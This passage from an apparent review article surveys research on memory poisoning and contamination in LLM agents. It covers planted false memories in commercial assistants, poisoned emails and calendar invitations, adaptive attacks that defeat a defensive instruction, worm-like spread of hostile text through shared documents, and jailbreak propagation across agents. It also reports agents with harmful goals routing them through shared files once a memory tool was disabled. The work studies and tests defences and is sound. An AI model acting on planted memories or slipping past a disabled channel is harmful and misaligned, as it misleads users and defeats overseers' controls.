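| Memory system | Later tasks affected: empty memory | After about 50 conversations | Runs affected at least once: empty memory | After about 50 conversations |
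|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 8.24% | 4.66% | 46.77% | 31.45% |
| Memora | 8.44% | 5.32% | 60.48% | 45.16% |
| Letta | 14.29% | 0% | 37.90% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 6.43% | 2.58% | 32.26% | 21.77% |
| Graphiti | 2.73% | 1.54% | 25.00% | 12.90% |

The attack now affected between 0% and 5.32% of later tasks. For A-MEM and Memora, the rate fell almost entirely because they retrieved the hostile text less often. A-MEM retrieved it in 38% of tasks, down from 70%, but the agent acted on the retrieved text about 12% of the time in both conditions. Letta's rate, which had been the most stable over long runs, dropped to zero. Yang and colleagues think Letta's existing memories changed what it promoted to the core block.

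So the objection to MINJA's conditions has some support, but even a low failure rate per task can add up over many tasks. At least one later task went wrong in 45% of Memora's runs, and if Dana's agent made one wrong payment, that could be enough to harm her.

Having many stored conversations may also protect less well against a carefully aimed attack. The 50 conversations covered everyday subjects, such as which documentaries to watch, and could crowd out the hostile text partly because that text often had little to do with the task. A false entry about Harrow Paper's bank details would closely match a request to pay Harrow Paper. Conversations about documentaries would hardly compete with it, just as material about parking permits didn't compete with the planted notes in Dana's shared folder.

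### False memories about the user

Commercial assistants mostly remember facts about their users. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a document gets an assistant to save an invented fact, for example that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain site. They call this sleeper memory poisoning because the saved fact may have no effect until a relevant conversation.

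The researchers used one reusable template for the attack text, with slots for different false memories, in 700 pairings of a document and a goal. Of these, 500 aimed to change what the assistant said and 200 to change what it did with tools. The researchers imitated each provider's prompts and memory tools as closely as they could, sometimes relying on leaked or reconstructed prompts. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories meant to change its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2%. Of those meant to change its actions, GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%.

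A smaller set of cases tracked the attack from start to finish. This table covers later requests on the same subject as the false memory, with a separate model choosing which memories to retrieve.

| Model | Action memory stored | Then retrieved | Then used | All three | All three, memories aimed at answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 90.1% | 86.3% | 63.0% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.0% | 98.7% | 83.3% | 65.0% | 58.0% |
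| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.0% | 100% | 100% | 3.0% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0% | 96.9% | 95.2% | 60.0% | 73.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 81.5% | 66.0% | 69.0% |

Claude's two 100% figures are based on only three stored memories. In a larger test, the researchers put false action memories into the context themselves, and Claude acted on 60% of those related to the task. Its protection therefore came from refusing to save false memories. The paper's headline range of 60% to 89% across models also comes from that test, so it measures only the last step, in which a model acts on a false memory already in its context.

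The attack worked far more often when the later request was related to the false memory. When it was unrelated, the whole chain succeeded at most 5% of the time. Pulipaka and colleagues explain that a false preference on the right subject looks like useful background. An assistant that falsely remembers Dana liking a certain brand can answer her question well and still recommend the brand. Because it can satisfy both her request and the attacker's, there is no obvious conflict for it to notice.

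The researchers then took some of the attacks that had succeeded in the laboratory and tried them by hand on the providers' websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. This is good evidence that laboratory successes carry over to real products, but it doesn't mean that 96% of all attacks work on Claude, because the test included only attacks that had already succeeded.

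### Does better memory mean more exposure?

Dash and colleagues conclude that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more freely are "proportionally easier to poison", and they describe an inherent tension between memory and security. However, they compared only two agents, which is too few to establish a proportion. MemoryDojo covered five memory systems and also tested recall by asking each agent a question about the 50 earlier conversations after the tasks. A-MEM and Memora had the best recall, at 77% and 75%, and also the largest shares of affected tasks. Across the five systems, the correlation between recall and the share of affected tasks works out at about 0.8.

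There are only five data points, and Graphiti doesn't fit the pattern. It remembered more than Mem0 (70% against 64%), but fewer of its tasks were affected (1.5% against 2.6%). It also completed more ordinary tasks than any of the other systems.

Memory is only useful if stored text changes what the agent does later, so its usefulness and its vulnerability to poisoning are likely to be connected. If an agent can't tell a good entry from a bad one, any change that raises $w$, $r$ or $a$ for useful memories will also raise it for hostile ones. Designers can reduce this trade-off by making the agent treat the two differently.

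Retrieving fewer memories can keep some false ones out of unrelated conversations. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a search that returned the closest entries from a store of 40 to 60. When they cut the number returned from 15 to five, false memories aimed at the assistant's answers turned up in unrelated conversations 3–6% of the time, down from 34–44%. In conversations on the right subject, these memories still turned up at least 90% of the time, so retrieving less doesn't keep out a false memory that is relevant. Useful memories would presumably still turn up too. The change made no difference to false memories aimed at the assistant's actions, which appeared in nearly every search.

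Another defence is to screen what goes into memory and what comes out. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent hostile emails and calendar invitations to office assistants built on five memory designs and four models. The agents stored about 98% of the attacks, and on average, those attacks changed later behaviour roughly 60% of the time.

Their strictest defence has a model score each candidate memory on seven points, including its source and whether it could change the agent's behaviour. Ordinary code combines the scores, and a second model looks for signs that the first was manipulated. When the agent later retrieves a memory, another check removes instructions and unverifiable claims that came from outsiders. With both stages in place, attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time on average for three of the models, and 20% of the time for the small Llama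 3.1 8B. On A-MEM, the match between the agent's answers and the correct ones usually fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This is the best evidence that much of the exposure comes from careless design. The simulated week used to test the agents included real changes, such as extended deadlines, so the defence had to let true updates through while stopping false ones. Being selective wasn't enough, because an existing filter that judges memories only by their usefulness let through 84% of the attacks on average. However, the attackers in these tests didn't know about the defence, and Torres and colleagues chose the weights in its formulas by intuition.

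Attackers who know about a defence can make it less effective. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to write an instruction telling models to save only what the user's own message asks them to save. With this instruction, GPT-5.5 stored 1.2% of false memories about answers, down from 99.8%, and Kimi K2.6 stored 6.2%, down from 95.0%. When the researchers rebuilt the attack to account for the instruction, the figures rose to 15.2% for GPT-5.5 and 64.6% for Kimi K2.6. Models given the instruction still reliably saved memories when users asked them to.

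A rule that only Dana's own typed words can create a memory would block a fraudster's false bank details, but it would also block genuine changes. If Harrow Paper emails to say that it now expects payment within 14 days, Dana would want the assistant to remember this, but she might never think to ask it to. The assistant could instead ask her to confirm each change that comes from an outside source. This would take some of her time but keep the genuine changes, as long as the questions are rare enough that she reads them before clicking "yes".

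## How contamination crosses users, tasks and agents

The poisoned memories described so far mostly affected the user whose assistant had saved them. But colleagues may share one assistant, a user may switch between jobs in one conversation, and agents hand work to each other. False text can then affect someone who had no contact with its source. This is cross-context contamination, which begins in one context and changes behaviour in another that was meant to be separate. What carries the text depends on whether it crosses between users, tasks or agents.

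| Boundary | Carrier | Why the receiving agent relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| User to user | A shared memory store or shared conversation | The entry looks like the agent's own past work, with no note of whom it was for |
| Task to task | The history of a session that covers several jobs | The user really did write the instructions, but for a different job |
| Agent to agent | Messages, files and summaries | The agent's job is to build on them, and it often can't see the original sources |

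Zhi and colleagues also cite a report of a software fault in LangGraph.js, a framework for building agents, in which data from one conversation thread got into another and affected the second thread's later tool calls.

### Sharing, leakage and contamination

Dana's firm would want some information to cross these boundaries. If a colleague tells the shared assistant that Harrow Paper now expects payment within 14 days, the assistant should remember this when Dana pays the next invoice. This sharing is intended, but sharing becomes contamination when the text makes the agent's work worse where it arrives.

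Leakage is a different problem, in which private information reaches someone who shouldn't have it. *Are You Sure?* (2026) gives a scenario where an assistant arranges a medical appointment, then books a flight and mentions the user's recent heart surgery in the airline's special requests field. The flight may be exactly what the user wanted. Leakage harms the person the information is about, while contamination harms the person whose task receives it. A single search can cause both, for instance by putting a colleague's confidential salary figure into Dana's budget.

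Some of the same controls apply to both. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests with synthetic users in which a search of a pooled memory store returned other users' entries. Giving each user a separate store prevented this, as did filtering entries by owner before the search or checking ownership afterwards. But any of these controls, applied strictly, would also keep the 14-day payment term from Dana.

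### One user's rule applied to another

Suppose a colleague preparing a forecast asks the assistant to round all costs to the nearest pound, and the assistant saves this instruction in shared memory. The following week, Dana asks it to pay an invoice for £1,840.60 and it pays £1,841. The rounding rule was fine for the forecast, but the assistant applied it to a payment. It made this mistake even though nobody attacked it or told it anything false.

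Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, call this unintentional cross-user contamination. To detect it, they run the same request twice, once with the original shared store $S$ and once with $S^+$, which also contains the earlier user's interaction:

$$y^-=f(u,x,R(S,u,x)),\qquad y^+=f(u,x,R(S^+,u,x))$$

Here $u$ is the later user, $x$ is the request, $R$ selects what to load from the store, and $f$ is the agent. If the added entry changes the result from $y^-$ to a worse $y^+$, the entry has contaminated the task.

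They tested two kinds of shared store, both with GPT-4o. One was the memory of EHRAgent, which writes database queries about hospital patients and reuses old queries as examples. The other was a simulated Slack workspace where the agent sees everyone's earlier conversations. They wrote 34 harmless rules and paired each with up to three related requests from later users. They kept only requests that the agent could handle correctly without the rule. The table gives the share of runs that each kind of rule contaminated.

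| What the rule governs | Example | MIMIC-III hospital data | eICU hospital data | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meaning of a term | "Last year" means the past 12 months | 59.3% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| How to process data | Round costs to whole numbers | 68.9% | 66.7% | 20.0% |
| How to do the job | Count each patient only once | 44.4% | 63.6% | 66.7% |
| All rules | | 59.6% | 70.7% | 57.4% |

The researchers chose rules that would cause an error if misapplied, then chose requests to which the agent might misapply them. GPT-4o often failed to notice that a rule was local, but the experiment didn't measure how often such rules and requests occur together in an ordinary office. These rates therefore don't show that colleagues who share an assistant spoil most of each other's work. The breakdown by type is also uncertain, since some of the cells include only three rules.

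Many of the errors would be hard for a user to spot. On the eICU data, 98% of the failures were wrong answers. On MIMIC-III, which has a more complicated set of tables, 41% of the failures produced no answer at all, so the user could at least see that something had gone wrong.

Yang, Li and colleagues also tried cleaning each interaction before saving it. A language model rewrote the record to keep the facts and useful steps but remove personal preferences, local definitions and formatting rules. If it couldn't separate them, it saved nothing. Contamination fell from 57% to 6% on Slack and from 71% to 33% on eICU, but only from 60% to 41% on MIMIC-III.

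The difference seems to come from the saved database code. The cleaner deleted the sentence asking for rounded costs, but the old query still contained a rounding function, and the agent copied it. A programmer could search for that one function, but a rule about how to do the whole job is harder to remove because it affects the order in which the query joins tables and adds up values. On MIMIC-III, cleaning reduced contamination by such rules only from 44% to 41%.

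It isn't always obvious which rules are local. In one Slack example, a user asks the agent to post meeting notes in the general channel. The agent explains that this channel is for official announcements and suggests another, and the user agrees. Later, someone else asks the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members. The benchmark's correct answer is the general channel, so posting elsewhere counts as contamination. But if the firm reserves that channel for announcements, the agent has arguably learned a rule that everyone should follow. The stored conversation is identical in both cases, and the agent has no record of who set the rule or how far it applies.

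Blocking all transfer also has a drawback. *FinEvo-Bench* (2026), a set of financial tasks for agents that learn from experience, compared agents that kept their experience from 20 kinds of work in one store with agents that started afresh for each kind. Across four agent designs, separation raised the average score by 1.09 to 4.17 points but added 0.02 to 0.12 compliance problems per task. Agents with mixed experience had carried over general habits such as checking evidence. The benchmark separated kinds of work, not users, but a firm choosing between shared and private memory for its staff could face a similar trade-off.

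### Several unfinished tasks at once

Dana might ask the assistant to pay a supplier, interrupt that task to have it book travel, and then return to the payment. Both tasks share one conversation, and every instruction in it came from Dana.

Microsoft researchers Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026), in *CORPGEN*, gave agents a long list of office tasks to complete in a single session lasting up to six hours. The agents operated ordinary programs such as Word and Excel through the screen, using GPT-5.1. The longer the list, the smaller the share of tasks they completed:

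| Agent | About 12 tasks | About 23 | About 35 | 46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFO2 | 8.3% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| OpenAI's computer-use preview | 16.7% | 13.0% | 11.4% | 8.7% |
| The same, with hierarchical planning | 25.0% | 17.4% | 12.9% | 14.1% |

The first column covers only 12 tasks, so 8.3%, 16.7% and 25.0% correspond to one, two and three completed tasks. UFO2 completed one task out of 12 and two out of 46, so its rate fell by about half even though it completed more tasks.

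Jaye and colleagues propose four causes for the decline: the context fills up, information from one task interferes with another, some tasks depend on others, and the agent has to keep deciding what to do next. Their example of interference is an agent that is working on both a sales report and an engineering report when it is told to "update the Q4 spreadsheet". They didn't measure the four causes separately, so the decline can't be attributed to interference alone.

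Their remedy doesn't settle the matter either. It combined hierarchical planning, summaries, tiered memory and subagents with separate contexts, and raised UFO2's completion rate on the 46 tasks from 4.3% to 15.2%. More than half of that gain came at the last step, when they let the agent copy records of earlier successes.

Chang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled experiment in *Switch-SWE*. They gave coding agents 200 programming tasks, each divided into stages. In one version, the agent worked through the stages without interruption. In the other, it also had to work on four unfinished tasks from the same software project between stages. Each task had its own copy of the code, so the agent couldn't lose its earlier edits or mix them up on disk. Both versions used the same requests for the main task and the same tests to score it.

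All seven agents did worse with interruptions, by 11.5 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 5 solved 53.5% of the tasks without interruptions and 41.5% with them. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 52.5% to 38.0%, and GLM-5.3 had the smallest drop, from 49.0% to 43.0%. The problem persists even in these recent models. *Use and Disuse* (2026) also reports that three existing agents with long-term memory lost performance when their tasks were interleaved.

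Some of the lost performance was contamination in the strict sense. One agent, for example, planned to submit changes from all the tasks instead of only the one requested. Other failures were closer to forgetting. Agents lost track of what they had finished, and in one case a later request led the agent to leave an earlier requirement undone.

Chang and colleagues found that interruptions lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points when the other tasks changed files in the same folders as the main task, and by 14.9 points when they didn't. If agents mainly confused similar tasks, the larger loss should have come from work in the same folders. The two groups contained different main tasks, so the comparison isn't clean, but it counts against confusion between similar tasks as the whole explanation. Work on nearby code may also have taught the agent something useful for the main task.

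They then built an add-on for the coding agent OpenCode. One part removes the history of unrelated tasks from the context, and the other keeps short notes on each task's requirements and progress.

| Share of main tasks solved | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions, no add-on | 46.5% | 49.0% |
| Interruptions, no add-on | 31.5% | 43.0% |
| Interruptions, unrelated history removed | 42.5% | 46.5% |
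| Interruptions, history removed and notes added | 47.0% | 48.5% |

Removing other tasks' history recovered 11 of the 15 points that DeepSeek had lost, which is good evidence that this text was harmful. But the removal also made the context much shorter, so the result doesn't show whether the text misled the model or merely crowded out what it needed. This distinction matters less when choosing a remedy, because the same filter helps in both cases.

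### From one agent to the next

*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes chains of agents longer than an assistant and its subagent. A researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer work in sequence, and each passes on only its text, with no sources and no indication of how certain it is. In the paper's example, the researcher gives a company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion, and the analyst has no document to check this against. By the time the reviewer reads the report, the wrong figure may support a profit margin, a comparison with competitors and a recommendation, all consistent with each other.

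*Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (2026) warns that when several agents repeat the same claim, later agents can mistake the repetition for independent support. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), a weak agent can also influence a stronger one that treats the weaker agent's output as part of its working instructions.

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, measured how far planted text travels along such a chain. Four agents acted in turn as Planner, Executor, Specialist and Validator. All four ran on GPT-4o-mini, but each had its own instructions and its own context. Wang planted false facts, preferences or instructions at the Planner only, and a separate model judged whether each agent's output reflected them. Without any checks, the results over 100 runs were:

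| | Planner | Executor | Specialist | Validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with contaminated output | 40 | 47 | 72 | 75 |

The final output was therefore contaminated in 75% of runs, and all four agents' outputs were contaminated in 39%. Once the planted text was visible, later agents almost never corrected it. The Planner's output showed contamination in 40 runs, and in 39 of those every later agent's output did too.

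At least 35 of the 75 contaminated final outputs came from runs in which the Planner's output had looked clean, so inspecting only that output would have missed nearly half of the failures. In these runs, the planted text must have passed through the Planner without any effect that the judge could see, then changed what a later agent did. For example, a preference for a certain programming language might not be visible until a later agent writes the code.

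Wang then added checks at every boundary between agents. One type of check cut contamination of the final output to 0%, and another cut it to 4%. With either type, the planted text still contaminated the output of at least one agent along the chain in 60% of runs.

The 0% result came from a check that compared outputs with reference answers generated before the planting. A working system would rarely have such answers, and Wang describes the check as an upper bound. Dana, for example, would need a clean copy of the right payment details, which are what she is using the four agents to find.

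The chain is also a weak stand-in for a current system. All four agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so they probably had the same blind spots. The 100 runs were 20 variations on each of five scenarios, with the model's randomness turned off, so they may be closer to five independent tests than to a hundred.

### Would a different model catch it?

A natural remedy is to have one model check another's work. Wang tested checks on single agents, running each type of check 20 times on each of eight models. When the same model reviewed the answer in a fresh context without the planted text, contamination fell by between 20% and 79%, with a median of 36.5%. An outside check reduced contamination to 10% or less for seven of the eight models. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate was 50% with no check, 25% with the fresh-context review and 0% with the outside check.

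The paper describes the outside check inconsistently, so it is unclear how strongly this result supports using a second model. Some passages describe a review by a different model, and others describe a comparison with reference answers. If the reviewer had those answers, its success is weak evidence of what a second model could do without them. Wang also didn't run a chain in which the four roles used different models.

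Asking a model to check itself in the original context was much less reliable. GPT-4o-mini stayed at 75% contamination in a separate test, and Claude Sonnet 4 went from 70% to 80%. Claude's increase was two extra runs out of 20, which could be chance, but neither model showed any sign of improvement. The same instruction cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate from 100% to 55%.

Contamination can spread between agents that run on different models because it is ordinary text, which any language model can read. The survey of long-term memory security describes experiments in which agents had harmful goals in their system prompts and could store those goals for a later agent to pursue, even one running on a different model. When the researchers disabled the memory tool, some agents used shared files instead.

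Separating agents' contexts may limit contamination more than varying their models. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested two simulated robots, Alice and Bob, whose software normally chose both robots' actions in a single call to one model. When hostile text appeared only in what Alice observed, Bob also behaved wrongly in three of five runs in one phase of the experiment and all five in another. The model delegated some of the hostile actions to Bob. When the software made a separate call for each robot, the injection stopped spreading from Alice to Bob, although they still shared a planner, a task list and a memory. Each condition had only five runs, and separate calls did not protect a robot from hostile text in its own observations.

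### Assistants that never communicate directly

Agents can affect each other without belonging to the same system. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies personal assistants that different people run independently, with private memories and no way to message each other. A poisoned document puts hostile text into one assistant's memory. The assistant later includes that text in a document it writes for its user, who sends it to someone else. The recipient's assistant reads the document, and the cycle can repeat.

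For Dana, this could begin with a supplier's letter and continue through her own reports, which her colleagues would have good reason to trust because they came from her. Blocking messages between agents wouldn't help, because people send the reports.

Whether such a chain dies out depends on how many new assistants each contaminated one reaches. Suppose $n$ other assistants read its documents, each saves the hostile text with probability $w$, and an assistant that has saved the text later copies it into a shared document with probability $c$. On average, each assistant that passes the text on leads to

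$$m=n\cdot w\cdot c$$

others that do the same. If $m$ is below 1, the chain tends to fade, and if it is above 1, it can grow. With invented values of $w=0.6$ and $c=0.1$, a letter that ten assistants read gives $m=0.6$, while a template that 30 assistants read gives $m=1.8$. An attack that rarely copies itself could therefore still spread through a document that everyone in the firm opens.

The same survey describes a much larger spread in a 2024 simulation, where a jailbreak passed from agent to agent among up to a million agents chatting in random pairs. All of them used one model, LLaVA-1.5. A population using several models might have a lower $w$, but people don't share documents at random. They send them to colleagues and customers, whose assistants are likely to treat the documents as relevant.

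## How an agent's own early errors shape later actions

An agent can also contaminate its own context without an attacker. If Dana's assistant misreads the £1,840 invoice as £1,480, it can repeat the wrong figure in the payment, the accounts and the next email to Harrow Paper. Whether such an error ruins a long task depends on how the agent handles it afterwards.

### If errors were independent

Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability $p$, regardless of earlier steps, and the agent never repairs a mistake. The probability that all $t$ steps succeed is then $p^t$. An agent with a 1% error rate per step would complete a 100-step task with probability $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$, so it would fail almost two-thirds of such tasks.

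Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to give the number of steps at which the success rate falls to a chosen level $s$:

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At 99% accuracy per step, an agent has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. Raising accuracy to 99.9% extends this to 693 steps. The feasible task becomes ten times longer through an improvement of less than one percentage point, which would be hard to detect in a short test.

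The calculation assumes that step 60 is equally likely to fail whether or not something went wrong at step 20. That is doubtful for an agent, because the output of step 20 is part of the input to step 60. The agent may reuse a wrong figure from step 20, or a history of mistakes may make it worse at unrelated steps. But this dependence can also help, because the agent can notice and correct a mistake that is still in its context.

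### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues tested how past mistakes affect a model using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and report the new running total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct answers are 88 and then 57.

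The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, which had to answer without any intermediate reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns. The models did lookup and addition almost perfectly over many turns when each was tested separately, so the difficulty seems to lie in combining them while keeping a running total.

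One wrong total makes every later total wrong, which would explain some of this decline. The researchers therefore scored each turn separately as well, checking only whether the model had added the right number to its previous answer, so a mistake at turn 10 didn't count against turn 11. Accuracy still fell as the runs went on.

A model's accuracy can fall over a long task because its context grows or because that context contains its earlier mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, smaller models did worse than they had at the start, so context length explained part of the decline. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model errs more often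 when its context contains its own earlier errors.

The larger models Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 were almost perfect even at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they too got worse as the researchers added errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to produce likely continuations, and a transcript full of wrong sums will probably continue with another one. The explanation fits the results, but the experiment measured only how the models behaved, so it can't confirm the cause.

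When the Qwen3 models ran in thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that developers train these models with rewards for getting a task right, which may weaken the tendency to continue whatever came before. Another is that the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. The Gemma 3 models still got worse as their history filled with errors, even when asked to reason step by step.

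Thinking also let models do much more within a single turn. Even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once without thinking. GPT-5 with thinking could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

The researchers also tried keeping only the most recent turns in the context of Gemma 3 12B, and the fewer turns they kept, the longer the model could continue the task accurately. This works for a running total because the latest total contains everything the model needs. Dana's assistant might need bank details that it read fifty steps ago, so clearing its context could cause problems that don't show up in this task.

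Telling models to check their previous total at each turn was less useful. The Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checks filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes during the checks.

The effect of self-conditioning in realistic work is harder to estimate. Sinha and colleagues read published records of failed agent runs and estimate that the agent kept repeating or building on its own mistakes in about 20% of failures on GAIA (general research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game). These are judgements based on how the failures looked. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it cannot do the step correctly, in which case a clean history would not help.

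### Losing count

A single error can also persist without causing any new ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored the parts of a long task separately. A small model, Qwen3-8B with thinking off, received 400 records one at a time. For each, it had to write how many records it had received so far, add two numbers and copy a code. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead.

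The model never lost count in 8,000 steps, and its error rate on the current record stayed below 0.5% per step, with no clear rise. Its error rate on duplicates, however, rose from about 0.2% to 1.1% per step after step 200. Part of that rise comes from the design, because codes that reappear after 150 or 300 steps can only do so late in the run. But Serval found that duplicate errors also became more common in the few runs with no earlier mistake of any kind. Self-conditioning therefore can't fully explain the late errors, though this comparison is based on only five late errors on each of two machines.

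Serval then changed one of the model's own answers, around step 100, to make its count 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the count was still exactly 10 too high about 16 to 20 steps later, because the model had correctly added one each time to the wrong number. Those steps would count as correct on Sinha and colleagues' turn-by-turn measure. So an early error can raise the rate of new errors, and it can also supply a wrong value to steps that are otherwise sound. Dana's £1,480 is an example of the second effect, and better arithmetic wouldn't correct it.

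When software put the true count before each new message, all 20 runs returned to it, usually within one step. A single reminder was much less reliable in another test, where Serval repeatedly inserted irrelevant text to disrupt the count and gave one reminder after the first error. Of the 15 runs that had an error, five never recovered, four recovered for good, and most of the others recovered only for a while.

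The irrelevant text, inserted before every record, made the model lose count in all 20 runs on each machine, but had no clear effect on how well the model processed the current record. A test that scored only the current record would have missed the damage. This is a reason for caution when adding retrieved documents or memories to help an agent. However, the finding comes from one small model on an artificial task, and counting is simpler than keeping a running total, which larger models failed to do in Sinha and colleagues' experiment.

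### Retrying with the failure still in view

When an agent fails a task, it often tries again in the same conversation, with the failed attempt still in its context. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, offers a simple model of this. A task has $T$ steps, and an attempt succeeds only if every step does. On a clean attempt, each step fails with probability $\varepsilon_0$. After a failed attempt, the rate rises to $\varepsilon_1$. The chances of success are therefore

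$$p_0=(1-\varepsilon_0)^T,\qquad p_1=(1-\varepsilon_1)^T$$

and the chance of succeeding within $K$ attempts is

$$P_K=1-(1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}$$

Suppose a task has ten steps, and an agent's error rate per step is 5% with a clean context and 10% when a failed attempt is still in its context. The first attempt succeeds with probability $p_0=0.95^{10}\approx 0.599$, and a second attempt with the failed one in context succeeds with probability $p_1=0.90^{10}\approx 0.349$. The probability that at least one of the two attempts succeeds is $0.599+0.401\times 0.349\approx 0.739$. If the second attempt starts with a clean context instead, that probability rises to $1-0.401^2\approx 0.839$.

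| Attempts allowed | Failed attempts stay in the context | Every attempt starts clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| 2 | 73.9% | 83.9% |
| 3 | 83.0% | 93.5% |

With these invented rates, three attempts with the earlier failures left in context do about as well as two attempts without them.

The formula follows from its assumptions, but the evidence that real agents behave this way is weak. Yang fitted the model to two published figures for a coding agent from the company Verdent, which solved 76.1% of tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been 98.6%. Yang chose $p_1$ to make the model produce 81.2%, so the almost exact match is not evidence for the model, and the same method could have matched any value between 76.1% and 98.6%. Yang then assumed that tasks have eight steps and concluded that a failure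 makes errors 7.1 times as likely. Assuming a different number of steps would change that ratio, which *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) repeats.

The low third-attempt figure also has a simpler explanation. Some tasks are harder than others, and those left over after a first failure are mostly the hard ones. This effect can be strong. In Yang's own data, another coding agent, USEagent, solved 33.2% of tasks at the first attempt and 49.5% within five, although each attempt started afresh. If every attempt had had the same 33.2% chance of success, the agent would have solved 86.7% within five. Yang's formula would give a success rate of about 7% for USEagent's later attempts and count the drop as contamination, which can't have occurred between fresh attempts. Yang acknowledges that the model leaves out differences in difficulty, but treats them as separate from the Verdent result.

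A proper test would retry tasks that an agent has just failed, both with and without the failed attempt in the context. Keeping the failed attempt might turn out to help, because it may contain an error message that shows what to change. Yang's advice that clearing the context is always beneficial assumes that $\varepsilon_1$ is larger than $\varepsilon_0$. The paper also derives an ideal number of steps per attempt, but because of a sign error, the number it gives as the best choice is actually the worst.

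### Kinds of early error

Kim, In and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, list four kinds of mistake that can spoil the steps after them. The examples here are Dana's.

| Early error | Example | What the assistant receives next |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty inference | It takes two invoices for the same amount to be duplicates and skips one | Nothing unusual |
| Wrong tool call | It puts the invoice number in the field for the amount | An error message, or an ordinary result if the tool accepts the number |
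| Misread result | It reads £1,840 as £1,480 | Nothing unusual |
| Wrong or stale information | It uses an account number from a form that the supplier has replaced | A payment confirmation |

Only the wrong tool call is likely to produce an error message. To catch the other mistakes, the assistant would have to compare its work with the source.

Kim and colleagues found a possible reason why models don't repair their earlier errors more often. They trained small classifiers to predict from the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B whether a step was correct. The classifiers worked well when the earlier steps were correct. The researchers then built cases in which the earlier steps contained an error, and compared a next step that continued the error with one that repaired it. Classifiers that used the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes for each token, rated the continuation above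 the repair at least as often as expected by chance, because they had learned to detect agreement with the earlier text.

Classifiers that used the model's attention patterns (which parts of the context it drew on) did better than chance on the same cases, so its activations contained some information about which step was right. The experiment doesn't show which step the model itself would have taken, and a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 is a poor guide to current agents.

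Researchers can study recovery more directly by inserting a mistake and letting the agent continue. In 2025, Xiong and colleagues, whose attacks on tool results were described earlier, cut off recorded tool-using runs partway through, added a faulty tool call, and compared how many tasks the agent completed with and without the error.

| Model | Wrong tool | Empty parameter | Wrong parameter name | Wrong parameter value |
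|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2% → 82.3% | 75.1% → 72.9% | 76.2% → 72.8% | 74.2% → 71.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 73.1% → 73.1% | 66.7% → 66.5% | 67.7% → 65.5% | 62.7% → 49.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.8% → 72.9% | 81.7% → 72.5% | 82.8% → 76.3% | 81.2% → 70.6% |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 75.3% → 70.7% | 70.0% → 59.2% | 73.8% → 61.8% | 70.8% → 50.5% |

These are completion rates, so they measure recovery only indirectly. GPT-4o's rate fell by 1.9 to 3.4 percentage points, so the inserted mistake rarely decided the outcome. For the three open models, a wrong parameter value lowered completion the most. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to weak reasoning and say that agents tend to trust the response to a faulty call. The form of the mistake probably matters too. A tool will often reject a missing or misnamed parameter, but a request for the wrong supplier's balance returns a valid balance for that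 supplier. The models are now old, and the researchers wrote the mistakes themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how often current agents recover from their own errors.

### Do longer tasks prove that agents repair their errors?

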